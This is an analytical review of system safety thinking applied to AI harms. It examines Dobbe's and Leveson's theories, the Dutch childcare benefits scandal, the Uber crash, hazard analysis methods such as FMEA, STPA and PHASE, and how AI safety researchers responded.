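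An organisation can detect drift through audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, but Dobbe warns that each of these can fail. People may behave differently when they expect an audit, and they will not report problems if nobody follows up or if they fear punishment. Leveson describes schemes that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Staff hid the less serious incidents, so nobody learned from them, and serious accidents increased.

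Dobbe uses the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate pressure on a whole company. Two of the planes crashed after nosedives their pilots could not stop. In his account, competition drove Boeing to put new engines on its 737s, and the company bypassed certain checks on how the engines would affect the flight software, which left the pilots confused. Aviation is known for its safety culture, so the case suggests that one company's decisions can undo protections that a whole industry has built. But Dobbe gives the case only a paragraph and does not discuss the regulator that certified the aircraft, although his method would require asking why it did not stop Boeing.

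Software makes these problems harder to control because it has few of the physical limits that keep machines simple. Designers can keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. In her 2012 book, Leveson traced nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander fits this pattern. Dobbe concluded that large language models were "unsafe by design" because they are complex and flexible and developers struggle to impose safety requirements on them. This conflicts with his own theory that safety depends on the whole system, which implies that a language model is neither safe nor unsafe until someone puts it to a particular use.

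### The process model

Developers usually train a machine learning system to minimize its average error. Dobbe objects that this absorbs many dangerous situations into one function without spelling any of them out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless car jolts its passengers once in 100 trips, with a penalty of 1, and crashes once in a million trips, with a penalty of 1,000. Jolts then add 0.01 to the expected penalty per trip and crashes add 0.001, so preventing all the jolts would reduce it ten times as much as preventing all the crashes. Engineers could raise the penalty for a crash, but they would still be trading crashes against comfort at some rate. A safety constraint instead rules out the states that lead to crashes, whatever the gain in comfort.

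Dobbe concedes that nobody had found a workable way to build such constraints into training at scale. He therefore wants engineers to expect the model to fail and to design the rest of the system accordingly. The process model serves this purpose. It treats the AI, and any people who act with it, as a controller that needs to meet four conditions, which Dobbe calls the goal, action, observability and model conditions. The goal has to include the safety constraints as well as the task, and a person who supervises an AI system needs a model of both the AI's behaviour and the process.

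A controller whose model does not match reality can make four kinds of error. It may take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dobbe applies the process model to a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many went deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles, and Dobbe also reports divorces and suicides.

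SyRI (System Risk Indication) was separate from the model in this case. The Dutch government used it to build risk profiles for several kinds of benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled SyRI unlawful, partly because the legislation did not show which facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk. Dobbe's chapter moves from SyRI to the childcare scandal in a single passage, so a reader could easily think both involved the same system. The tax office also kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, for which the finance ministry was fined €3.7 million. Some of the parents were on the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl (2022), but it covered more than benefits.

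The model in the childcare case belonged to Toeslagen, the tax office's benefits department. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how it worked. Toeslagen had used the model since 2013 and trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and scored it from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand but could not see why the model had selected them. A high score could delay a family's payments and lead to a request for documents.

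One indicator was whether the claimant was Dutch. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, not being Dutch raised the score, though Toeslagen's director said this indicator alone could not produce a high score. The authority ruled this discriminatory. Foreign parents may also be entitled to the benefit, for example if they are EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality. An indicator that combined nationality with registration and residence permits would have predicted entitlement more accurately.

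These findings correct Dobbe's account on two points. He writes that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income level. The authority found discrimination by nationality but could not establish racial discrimination, and it did not investigate income. Dobbe also writes that the system wrongly classified families as fraudulent. The model estimated the risk that a claim was incorrect, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also defines it. Accusing someone of fraud was a further step that people at the tax office had to take.

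The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they held a second nationality. Press coverage confused the matter by reporting that the tax office had targeted people for holding two nationalities (Associated Press, 2020). Toeslagen did look up claimants' nationalities, sometimes including second ones, in separate investigations of organised fraud. In one, it requested data on 6,047 people to find claimants with Ghanaian nationality, although its own scan found no link between nationality and abuse.

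| Condition | What a controller needs | What Toeslagen had |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A task, and safety constraints to respect while doing it | The task of finding incorrect claims, with no constraint to protect families from wrong decisions |
| Action | The power to change the state of the system | The power to withhold payments, demand documents and reclaim money |
| Observability | Feedback about the state of the system | A score that staff could not explain, based partly on an illegitimate input |
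| Model | A picture of how the thing it controls behaves | A picture of what incorrect claims look like, with nothing about what a mistake would do to a family |

Toeslagen easily met one of the four conditions because it had great power over families, so Dobbe isn't quite right that the case shows the "sheer lack of a process model". But it had little of what it needed to use that power safely. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included the effects of errors on families' finances and health. Its designers could then have set constraints against unjustified accusations, including proper ways for families to challenge a decision.

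The case also contains all four kinds of control error, though Dobbe does not sort it this way. Reclaiming thousands of euros over a tiny mistake was an unsafe action, and the courts failed to take a necessary action when they did not stop it. The timing was wrong because Toeslagen paid families before checking their claims and usually asked for the money back long afterwards. The nationality indicator stayed in use too long. Toeslagen removed it in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had judged it unfair.

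Most of these errors occurred outside the model. Toeslagen's director told the data protection authority that the model was supposed to catch mistakes early, so that families would avoid large repayments later. The debts came from a policy of harsh enforcement, which politicians had encouraged from 2011 and which intensified after a criminal gang used Bulgarians' names to collect Dutch benefits. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised Toeslagen's approach as disproportionately harsh. In July of that year the tax office told the authority that it did not hold data on Dutch claimants' second nationalities or use nationality to select claims for extra checks. Toeslagen's director did not acknowledge until April 2019 that these statements were wrong or incomplete, which left the authority with false feedback for almost two years.

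The courts were another part of the safety control structure. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who said the law had not required the tax office to demand such repayments or the courts to approve them. In his view the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, had failed.

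This evidence supports Dobbe's theory better than it supports his statement that AI played a central role in causing the harm. The authority did not say how many of the ruined families the model had selected. Even without the nationality indicator, the model would have sent claims to an office that could demand all the money back over a small error. But the indicator was a fault that exposed foreign parents to more checks and delays, and fixing it would have helped them.

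The model and the institution may also have reinforced each other. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), which fined the finance minister €2.75 million, records the minister's explanation that Toeslagen added the indicator because of findings from its earlier inspections. If inspectors had already been checking foreigners more closely, the model would have learned from their choices, as a policing model learns from patrols. The authority did not report testing whether this had happened.

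### Macrae's five domains of risk

Dobbe chose his cases to illustrate lessons he already accepted. Carl Macrae of Nottingham University Business School worked more systematically, though on only one accident. His *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) analysed 48 reports on Uber's crash in Tempe, of which 18 came from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled every relevant factor, grouped the labels under broader concepts, and compared the result with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns in five domains.

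| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of the system depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and safety management | Nobody had the dedicated job of managing the safety of test driving |
| Technological | The machine's abilities and limits | The software reportedly disengaged every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash |
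| Epistemic | Gaps in what the organisation knows and learns | Several near misses reportedly went without review for days |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Staff could not halt testing when they had a safety concern |

The study is most useful where it traces a software fault to a decision by managers. In November 2017 Uber reportedly issued new targets that allowed no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later the company removed emergency braking from the driving software to reduce sudden manoeuvres, and justified the change as a way to avoid surprising other road users. Testing only the software could have shown that it would not brake hard, but not that pressure to please passengers may have been the reason. This part comes from press reports, not the NTSB.

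Raji and Dobbe had already used this crash, and Dobbe's chapter uses it again, so Macrae adds detail to their account but doesn't test it on new evidence. He also coded the reports with theories of organisational accidents in mind, which made organisational patterns easier to find. He calls the framework provisional and says researchers still need to test how well it explains failures elsewhere. The framework also treats technology as a separate domain, so it doesn't support the idea that hazards lie in institutions instead of machines.

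Macrae illustrates how the framework might apply elsewhere with a model that helped decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The model rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. These patients did do better in the data, but only because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who followed the model might have withheld the treatment that produced the good results.

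### Does a wide boundary make everything a cause?

An analyst of the Dutch case could list the model, the caseworkers, the ministers, the courts and the criminal gang, and still not know what to change. Under system safety's rule, the analyst would include only what the designers can partly control. That would exclude the gang's decision to commit fraud but include the policy of paying first and checking later.

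How much can be controlled, however, depends on who does the analysis. A data analyst at Toeslagen could remove an indicator, a minister could change enforcement policy, and parliament could change the law. A data analyst who considered only what they could change would leave out most of what harmed the families. Dobbe proposes dividing responsibility for the hazards across the whole safety control structure, but that works only if somebody has the authority to bring all these parties together.

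Other researchers doubt that any control structure could be good enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply the ideas of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators cannot foresee and are tightly coupled, so that a failure in one part quickly affects the others. Bianchi and colleagues considered AI already complex and expected it to become tightly coupled as developers connected models to one another and to other equipment. They added that AI is easy to obtain, which multiplies the places where it can fail, and that its accuracy is limited.

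The critics suggest loosening the coupling where possible. For instance, a car that takes spoken instructions could show a confirmation screen before acting on them. But the screen only helps if a person notices the mistake, and Leveson's lesson about operators gives reason to doubt that people will keep noticing. Leveson is more optimistic about control in general. She credits aviation's large fall in accidents to engineers and regulators who designed the whole air transport system for safety.

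Both theories are hard to refute. Any number of safe years is consistent with the belief that an accident is only a matter of time, and someone who blames accidents on inadequate control can find an inadequate control after any accident. The practical difference is that Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies because their risks outweigh their benefits. Dobbe also allows for that conclusion, suggesting that a hazard analysis could show when not to use AI at all.

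### Learning without blame

Leveson writes that an investigation should not aim to assign blame, even to management. This fits poorly with the critics' political aim of making companies and governments answer to the people they harm. A family that lost its home may reasonably want someone held responsible, and officials could avoid that by blaming "the system".

Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes misread system safety as a way to divert accountability from humans. He replies with Sidney Dekker's idea of a just culture, in which people feel safe to share information about what went wrong. Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, asks organisations to settle how they will judge apparently risky acts, who will take part in these judgements, who will choose those people, and how staff can appeal. Staff can then report a mistake knowing how others will deal with it.

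Macrae describes a stricter arrangement in aviation, where one process determines liability and another helps the industry learn. People may not be punished on the basis of information they share for safety purposes. This answers much of the objection, since investigators can learn from a pilot's mistake while a court still decides whether the airline must pay. In the Dutch case, too, the data protection authority fined the minister without singling out individual caseworkers.

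But the arrangement depends on honest reporting, and the tax office had given its regulator false information. Just culture also mainly protects people who work in an organisation. It might give a nurse a fair hearing, but patients and benefit claimants need courts, compensation and public inquiries. Leveson herself notes that withholding blame does not prevent the same events from happening again.

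### Setting priorities without probabilities

A regulator with ten inspectors cannot examine every hazard, so it would usually multiply the probability of each loss by its size and start with the largest result. Leveson points out that experts dispute the accuracy of such figures for complex systems. She proposes instead that engineers eliminate a hazard if they can, otherwise make it rarer, and as a last resort limit the damage. For the hospital tubes, different connectors eliminate the hazard, written procedures make it rarer, and a way to spot and reverse a wrong connection limits the damage.

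This order helps a hospital decide what to do about the tubes, but not whether to spend its money on tubes or on infection control. Leveson also accepts that eliminating a hazard may require unacceptable sacrifices in cost or efficiency, and weighing those sacrifices still requires some estimate of how often the harm would occur.

The objection is weaker against what Leveson actually wrote, which is only that there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilistic analysis. She writes that systems theory should add to statistical methods, not replace them, and she trusts controlled studies to show whether a drug is safe for a new use. Once someone had decided which losses nobody should have to accept, a regulator could use constraints to rule those out and probabilities to set priorities among the rest.

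### Who decides which losses count?

System safety does not determine which losses are unacceptable. Leveson leaves that to the stakeholders, and her methods can be used to prevent whichever losses they name. If Toeslagen had carried out a hazard analysis in 2013, when fraud was the main political concern, its managers could have defined the accident as a payment to a fraudster and the hazard as any payment made before a check. They could then have followed every step of the method while adding constraints that delayed payments to many more families.

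Dobbe partly concedes this at the end of the chapter, where he writes that system safety methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". He does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants organisations to make it explicit and to let vulnerable people take part in designing the system and its control structure. Dutch parents who took part could have named ruinous repayments as a loss to prevent. Dobbe does not say who should give them this role, or what should happen if ministers disagree with them.

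## Could companies and public bodies put system safety into practice?

Even if Dutch parents had helped to name the losses their benefits office should prevent, officials would still have needed a procedure for working out how those losses might happen, time to follow it, and managers willing to act on the results. Safety engineers have such procedures, and researchers close to the critics have adapted some of them to AI. People who work on AI risks find these methods sensible, and researchers have applied them to real systems. There is much less evidence that a busy organisation would use them, or that they would prevent harm.

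### An audit from inside the company

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed an audit that a company's own employees would carry out before a product's release. Outside auditors usually test a finished product and cannot see its training data. Employees can examine the data and the development process while the company can still change or abandon the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues called the audit "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", the opposite of how companies typically develop AI.

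| Stage | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Review what the product is for and whom it could harm |
| Mapping | Find out who is building what, interview them, and start a list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that describe the data and the model, or fill the gaps |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that matter most |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles, then plan repairs or recommend stopping |

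The group borrowed practices from the medical device, finance and aerospace industries. Makers of medical devices maintain a design history file, a record of how they identified and dealt with risks. They also judge risk by intended use, so an algorithm needs closer scrutiny when it looks for tumours than when it looks for cats. In finance, internal auditors have free access to staff and records. Aerospace engineers use checklists, traceability (the ability to follow a requirement to the part of the design that meets it) and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA. Auditors would start an FMEA during the mapping stage, use it to decide what to test, and update it with the results.

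Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit with two imaginary clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Auditors find that it may exclude some autistic people and people whose culture treats smiling differently, so they suggest training it on more varied data and letting customers choose whether to use the feature. The other wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the auditors may recommend delaying or cancelling the project.

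The second example includes the option of not building a system, which Dobbe and colleagues also wanted developers to keep. But its client is invented, so it can't show what a real company would do if its auditors advised against a profitable product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that employees share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The auditors also judge the product mainly by the company's own declared principles, which may not cover every harm that outsiders care about.

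### Scoring failures in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses a classifier to score claims for fraud risk. Caseworkers check the highest-scoring claims, and a separate department collects any money that families owe.

A team conducting an FMEA lists what each part or step should do and how it could fail. For each failure, the team identifies the effect, the cause and any existing check that might catch it. It then scores the failure from 1 to 10 on severity (*S*), likelihood of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), and multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number.

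One possible failure is that the classifier gives an honest claim a high score because an employer sent in wage data late. The team might score severity at 8, because the office could stop the family's payments, and occurrence at 5. It might score detection at 7, because caseworkers see the same outdated wages as the classifier. These scores are invented, but the calculation is the standard one:

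*S* × *O* × *D* = 8 × 5 × 7 = 280

The team would deal with this failure before one that scored 100. On the standard detection scale, a high score means a failure is hard to detect. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures people are most likely to detect. The detection score of 7 would then become a 4, and the total would fall to 160. The office would give the failure a lower priority because its staff were unlikely to notice it.

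The number also depends on a value judgement that it doesn't show. A failure with a severity of 4 would also score 280 if its occurrence score were 10 and its detection score were 7. Whether a family's lost income gets a severity of 8 or 4 depends on who does the scoring, and managers worried about fraud might choose differently from parents.

### The mark that collectors misread

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas from her theory of safety as control, starts by identifying the losses people want to prevent. In the benefits office, the analysis would have four steps.

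1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A family could lose its home. The hazard is that an honest family has a debt it cannot repay on the terms the office sets.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The classifier directs caseworkers to claims, caseworkers pass cases to collectors, and collectors set the terms of repayment. Appeals and missed payments should provide feedback.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** Analysts check every control action for the four kinds of control error: a wrong action, a missing one, bad timing and wrong duration.
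4. **Work out how each unsafe action could come about.** Analysts look for missing feedback, bad decision rules and mistaken beliefs.

In the third step, the analysts might write, "The collectors do not offer a payment plan to a family that made an honest mistake, which leaves the family with a debt it cannot repay." In the fourth step, they might ask what the collectors believe about the family and where they got that belief.

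In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Caseworkers could tick a box labelled "1x1" to show that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been wrongly told that a ticked box meant verified fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan.

An FMEA of the classifier would miss this unsafe action because it can happen without the classifier failing. The classifier could score the claim correctly, the caseworker could tick the right box, and the database could pass the mark on intact. An FMEA of the whole repayment process could include the misreading, but only if someone thought of it. Analysts using STPA are more likely to think of it because they have to examine each controller's beliefs.

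Enbergs and colleagues also found a feedback loop. The tax administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and its risk models flagged any signal associated with these people for a manual check. Until 2019, it also used data from the list to train and test the models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. The data protection authority's reports provided weaker evidence that officials' suspicions shaped the models.

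But Enbergs and colleagues did their analysis after the failures were known. They cite a 2021 investigation by the accountancy firm PwC for the misread box and for the time people spent on the list. Their analysis shows that STPA can sort known failures into familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that officials using it in 2013 would have foreseen them. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* is also retrospective. It examines a model that officials in a major Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud, and identifies five types of hazard that could have followed the model's introduction.

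### What thirty practitioners thought

In interviews between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies what they thought of both methods. The group consisted of 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers, all working on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most came from large multinational companies.

The interviews usually lasted an hour. The interviewer first asked about current practice, then spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Interviewer and participant then discussed each method for about ten minutes, including how the participant might apply it to a system they had assessed. Nobody carried out a hazard analysis, and the participants had no expertise in safety engineering. Their answers were first reactions,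 which can show whether the methods appeal to practitioners but not whether the methods work.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What practitioners found useful | Ordered steps for thinking about failures, close to exercises that some already did | Starting from people's values and losses, and seeing how models, people and organisations affect one another |
| What they found difficult | Accounting for the social setting, listing the separate functions of a large model, and being sure they had found every failure | Deciding where the system ends, reducing social relationships to control and feedback, and learning unfamiliar concepts |

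Practitioners wanted more structure because their existing work had little. They had no agreed definition of a social or ethical risk, and an engineer called the tests for such risks "bespoke for every project". Some also struggled to put numbers on risks. One researcher could not say whether a future harm was 10 or 90 per cent likely, which would make it hard to give an honest occurrence score. STPA avoids that problem, but its second step requires a model of the entire system, and another researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write one down.

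Participants also doubted that either method would suit a system with no defined application or with many. A team can ask how collectors might misread a fraud score, but a company that releases a general language model doesn't know who all its users will be or what they will use it for.

Most of the other obstacles would affect any method. Companies reward product teams for launching products, so teams may see a risk assessment as a delay. Some ethics reviews are optional, and the people who find a problem may have no power to get it fixed. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change their incentives dramatically before engineers could do this work. Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of its results.

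Rismani and colleagues concluded that these methods provide useful structure but cannot settle whether a technology is good for society. They gave the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make it slightly safer, but would not address the objection that software should not make that judgement at all.

### Is the method too hard, or are the incentives wrong?

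An earlier study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), included people with more direct experience of hazard analysis. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic contacted 37 people and interviewed eight, including a safety lead at a company developing autonomous vehicles, several consultants and a professor of software engineering. They thought the response might have been low because talking about known risks can create legal liability. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in safety than most.

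Even so, only one participant described a formal, tracked process at their company. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets that they had to update by hand. One participant had developed a new method and tried it at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule. A consultant's client had trouble training and supporting staff in STPA. The professor taught students a related method but saw no sign that they used it afterwards.

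Martelaro and colleagues mainly blamed methods that don't meet practitioners' needs, and set out to design easier tools. Their interviews partly support this view, but also showed that teams mostly used formal methods where regulation required them, as in aerospace and finance. Some organisations had avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later hold them responsible. Easier tools would not change that. Rismani and colleagues expected the organisational problems to persist whichever method a company chose, which seems more convincing.

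Companies can change incentives without waiting for a law. One participant had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if they reported a potential failure that later occurred. Unlike the rewards for low accident counts that Leveson describes, this bonus encouraged people to speak up. However, an employee might earn more from a failure that happened than from one the company prevented.

### Dutch public bodies

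Public bodies don't have to sell products, but they have other problems. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed 12 professionals from ten Dutch government organisations. Some built or managed machine learning systems, and others worked for agencies that supervise them.

Interviewees described cases in which nobody had a full view of the system. In one, a citizen repeatedly suffered wrong decisions. When officials brought everyone involved together, they found that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that issued it. This is the same kind of mistake as the misread "1x1" box. One manager said that when several people share responsibility, each may assume that things will probably be all right.

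Public bodies also face conflicts that a better procedure would not remove. A fraud team that explains which variables its model uses may help people avoid detection. A data scientist pointed out that testing whether an algorithm is sexist requires data on gender, which an office might prefer not to hold for privacy reasons. A hazard analysis could reveal these conflicts, but someone would still have to decide which aim takes priority.

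Delfos and colleagues compared the interviews with Leveson's theory. The professionals recognised many of the risks it describes, including poor safety culture, complicated organisations and lack of knowledge. They did not mention explicit safety goals and constraints, the inclusion of systemic factors in design, safety control structures, or the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues concluded that these topics deserve more attention.

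This is reasonable advice, but the study was not a demanding test of the theory. If an interviewee mentioned a factor the theory predicted, the researchers counted that as support, and if nobody did, they treated the omission as a gap in current thinking. They also asked broadly about "the risks" and how to reduce them, so an official who said nothing about drift may still have known about it. None of the interviewees tried a hazard analysis as part of the study.

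### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further by analysing three real applications: a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically, and artists' use of image generators to make storyboards. From these cases, the researchers developed a version of STPA called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

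PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes how analysts apply them. Analysts consider loss of privacy and creativity as well as death and injury. They examine how a team collects data and builds a model, because developers have more control over those activities than over what the model learns. They also look for hazards that appear when a model changes after release but its safeguards stay the same.

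Analysts using PHASE also account for shifts in control between people and software. If a hospital lets doctors ignore the sepsis alarm, the doctors are in control and the alarm gives them feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the alarm in effect controls the doctors. The software is identical in both cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal the difference.

The analyses identified 33 unsafe control actions in the sepsis case and 47 in the storyboard case. Many of those in the storyboard case concerned relations between teams. For example, an overworked responsible AI team might deliver its requirements too late, leading the product team to filter the training data with old settings and leave harmful images in it. An engineer who examined only the finished model might find the images without learning why they were there.

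This is good evidence that a trained researcher can apply STPA to AI, but the work took a lot of time and access to developers. Rismani and colleagues chose projects whose developers would work closely with them. The lead author met two researchers regularly over eight months for the insulin case, and conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the storyboards. The group also tested the guideline on graduate students and at workshops, and revised it in response. The tests on students don't show whether someone using the guideline at a company could persuade a product manager to postpone a launch.

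The results also depend on the analyst, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. Their worked example for COMPAS, the criminal risk score, lists four losses: the developer's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. It does not list an assault by someone released because of a low score. A victims' group would probably have added that, and a defendant might have put wrongful imprisonment first. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds, and argue that a written list at least lets others see and challenge what it omits.

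### Does hazard analysis prevent harm?

None of these studies measures whether hazard analysis reduces harm from AI. The PHASE guideline mentions an earlier comparison of FMEA and STPA on image generators. The researchers found that STPA gave more structure and took better account of the setting, but the guideline does not report how many hazards each method found or whether any later caused harm. Enbergs and colleagues did not compare STPA with another method.

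Supporters can point to industries that have used safety engineering for decades. Raji and colleagues cite one commercial airline accident per two million flights, but they credit this to the joint efforts of manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators. The figure therefore does not show how much hazard analysis contributed. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who doubt that some of these methods are useful even in established industries, where practice seems to follow regulation more than evidence.

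A fairer test would give the same unfinished system to several teams, have some use STPA and others their usual review, and record which hazards each team found before release. Researchers could then follow the system in use to see which hazards mattered. Counting the hazards each team found would not be enough, because a team that lists 47 unsafe control actions might spend its time on the wrong ones.

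To prevent harm, the organisation would also have to turn its findings into safety requirements and enforce them. For the misread box, a requirement might bar collectors from refusing a payment plan until a named caseworker confirms fraud. The PHASE guideline describes this step briefly but does not cover how to develop the requirements. Managers would also have to accept a delay or spend money at this step.

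## How did AI safety researchers respond, and what did the two communities share?

Few AI safety researchers seem to have answered the critics' papers directly. CHAI, the laboratory where Gilbert had worked, published a two-sentence notice, *Tom Gilbert Article to Appear in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which summarised *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* without agreeing or disagreeing with it. The fullest response is a blog post, *Your AI Safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline*, by someone taking an introductory AI safety course that assigned the article in its first week.

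The blogger noted that Dobbe and colleagues took their examples from driverless cars, content curation and biased algorithms, and did not consider AI that could do almost anything a person can. If AI improves gradually, regulators can consult people and correct mistakes, as they have with driverless cars. If it improves very quickly, one mistake could be catastrophic, so developers must solve the technical problem before release, as engineers do with a nuclear power station's emergency cooling. The blogger thought it safer to plan for rapid progress because money for safety research was scarce.

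This exposes a weakness in a framework of endless deliberation, since feedback is useful only while somebody can still act on it. But a nuclear power station is a poor example of safety that engineers can settle in advance, because its cooling also depends on operators, maintenance crews and inspectors. The blogger also treated consultation as a way to make people feel heard, whereas Dobbe and colleagues valued dissent because it reveals errors. Who can stop a release matters more when there is less time to correct a mistake.

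Raji and Dobbe seem to have received no reply even this long, so these papers prompted little debate. But AI safety researchers were working on some of the same problems, and a few had started before the critics published.

### Gaps in the contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared a machine's reward function to an employment contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, more than a year before the first version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, both worked with CHAI. A complete contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, courts cannot verify everything, and drafting costs money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified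 rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also counted unfair algorithms as an alignment problem, although the 2016 agenda had left fairness to other researchers.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the idea with an example from the 2016 agenda, in which a robot moving a box may knock over a vase. A person whose contract pays for each box moved, and does not mention vases, will still walk around one. The law, the employer's likely reaction and the worker's own guilt supply the term the contract leaves out. But the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe that breaking it will delay their recovery. No general penalty for disturbing the room could cover all these cases.

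The economics of contracts also explains why more measurement can make a machine behave worse. Designers can easily reward a driverless car for speed but struggle to reward it for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed will therefore discourage cooperation, so a weaker one may work better.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conceded much of the critics' first argument. They accepted that no specification is complete and that a community has to judge what is acceptable. They added that society can't derive a coherent measure of welfare from individual preferences alone, so some people's values will lose out. But their remedy was still to design a machine that could predict which actions its community would punish and count that against those actions, and they left open whether robots would need new legal institutions. Such a machine would have nothing to predict where no rule exists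 yet, as with the first delivery robots on a pavement. When a human worker judges wrongly, courts and employers can also step in, and a robot that predicts their reactions does not replace them.

At a November 2023 meeting at Stanford of researchers from both communities, Hadfield-Menell used alignment theory to argue for including more people (Valenzuela and Harding, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had shown that a machine maximising a score that omits something its owner cares about will, under mild assumptions, eventually make the owner arbitrarily worse off. The mathematics is the same if each omitted item is a different person's interest.

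Suppose a traffic controller divides 60 seconds of green light among three roads but counts delays on only two of them. Moving seconds from the third road to the other two shortens the delays it counts, so it will do this until the third road gets no green light and drivers there wait forever. Leaving those drivers out of the objective therefore actively harms them. Participants at the workshop pointed out that the result assumes the omitted interests are independent of the others. If the queue on the third road blocked the other two, clearing it would also shorten the delays the controller counts. The result is a reason, in engineers' own terms, to ask who is missing from a specification, but it doesn't show how to divide the green light once all three roads count.

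### Asking people what they value

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, considered how a machine might learn values by asking people questions. They warned that emotion, bias and limited rationality would affect the answers, and that only experiments on people could show how. They also drew on fairness research. They noted that a rule that mentions gender works only if the machine can recognise gender, and cited Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on Black women than on white men.

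*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concedes that engineers lacked knowledge that other disciplines could supply, but it still treats values as something for a machine to learn. It defines values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. Dobbe and colleagues doubted that a shared standard always exists. The paper also proposes that social scientists study the people who answer questions about their values, but not the company that asks the questions.

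Two AI companies later tried to consult a wider range of people about rules for AI. At the Stanford workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a language model and proposed their own. A model trained on the rules that won enough support performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed slightly less bias. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind ran focus groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States. The rules drawn from these discussions differed in important ways from those developers had used.

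Both projects treat the choice of values as more than a technical job, but the companies still designed the process and decided what to do with the results. Participants at the workshop questioned whether a leading AI developer could give such a process democratic legitimacy, and whether requiring consensus would favour majority views. They also noticed that advocacy groups, which could have supplied the organised dissent that Dobbe and colleagues wanted, were absent.

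### Incentives and competition

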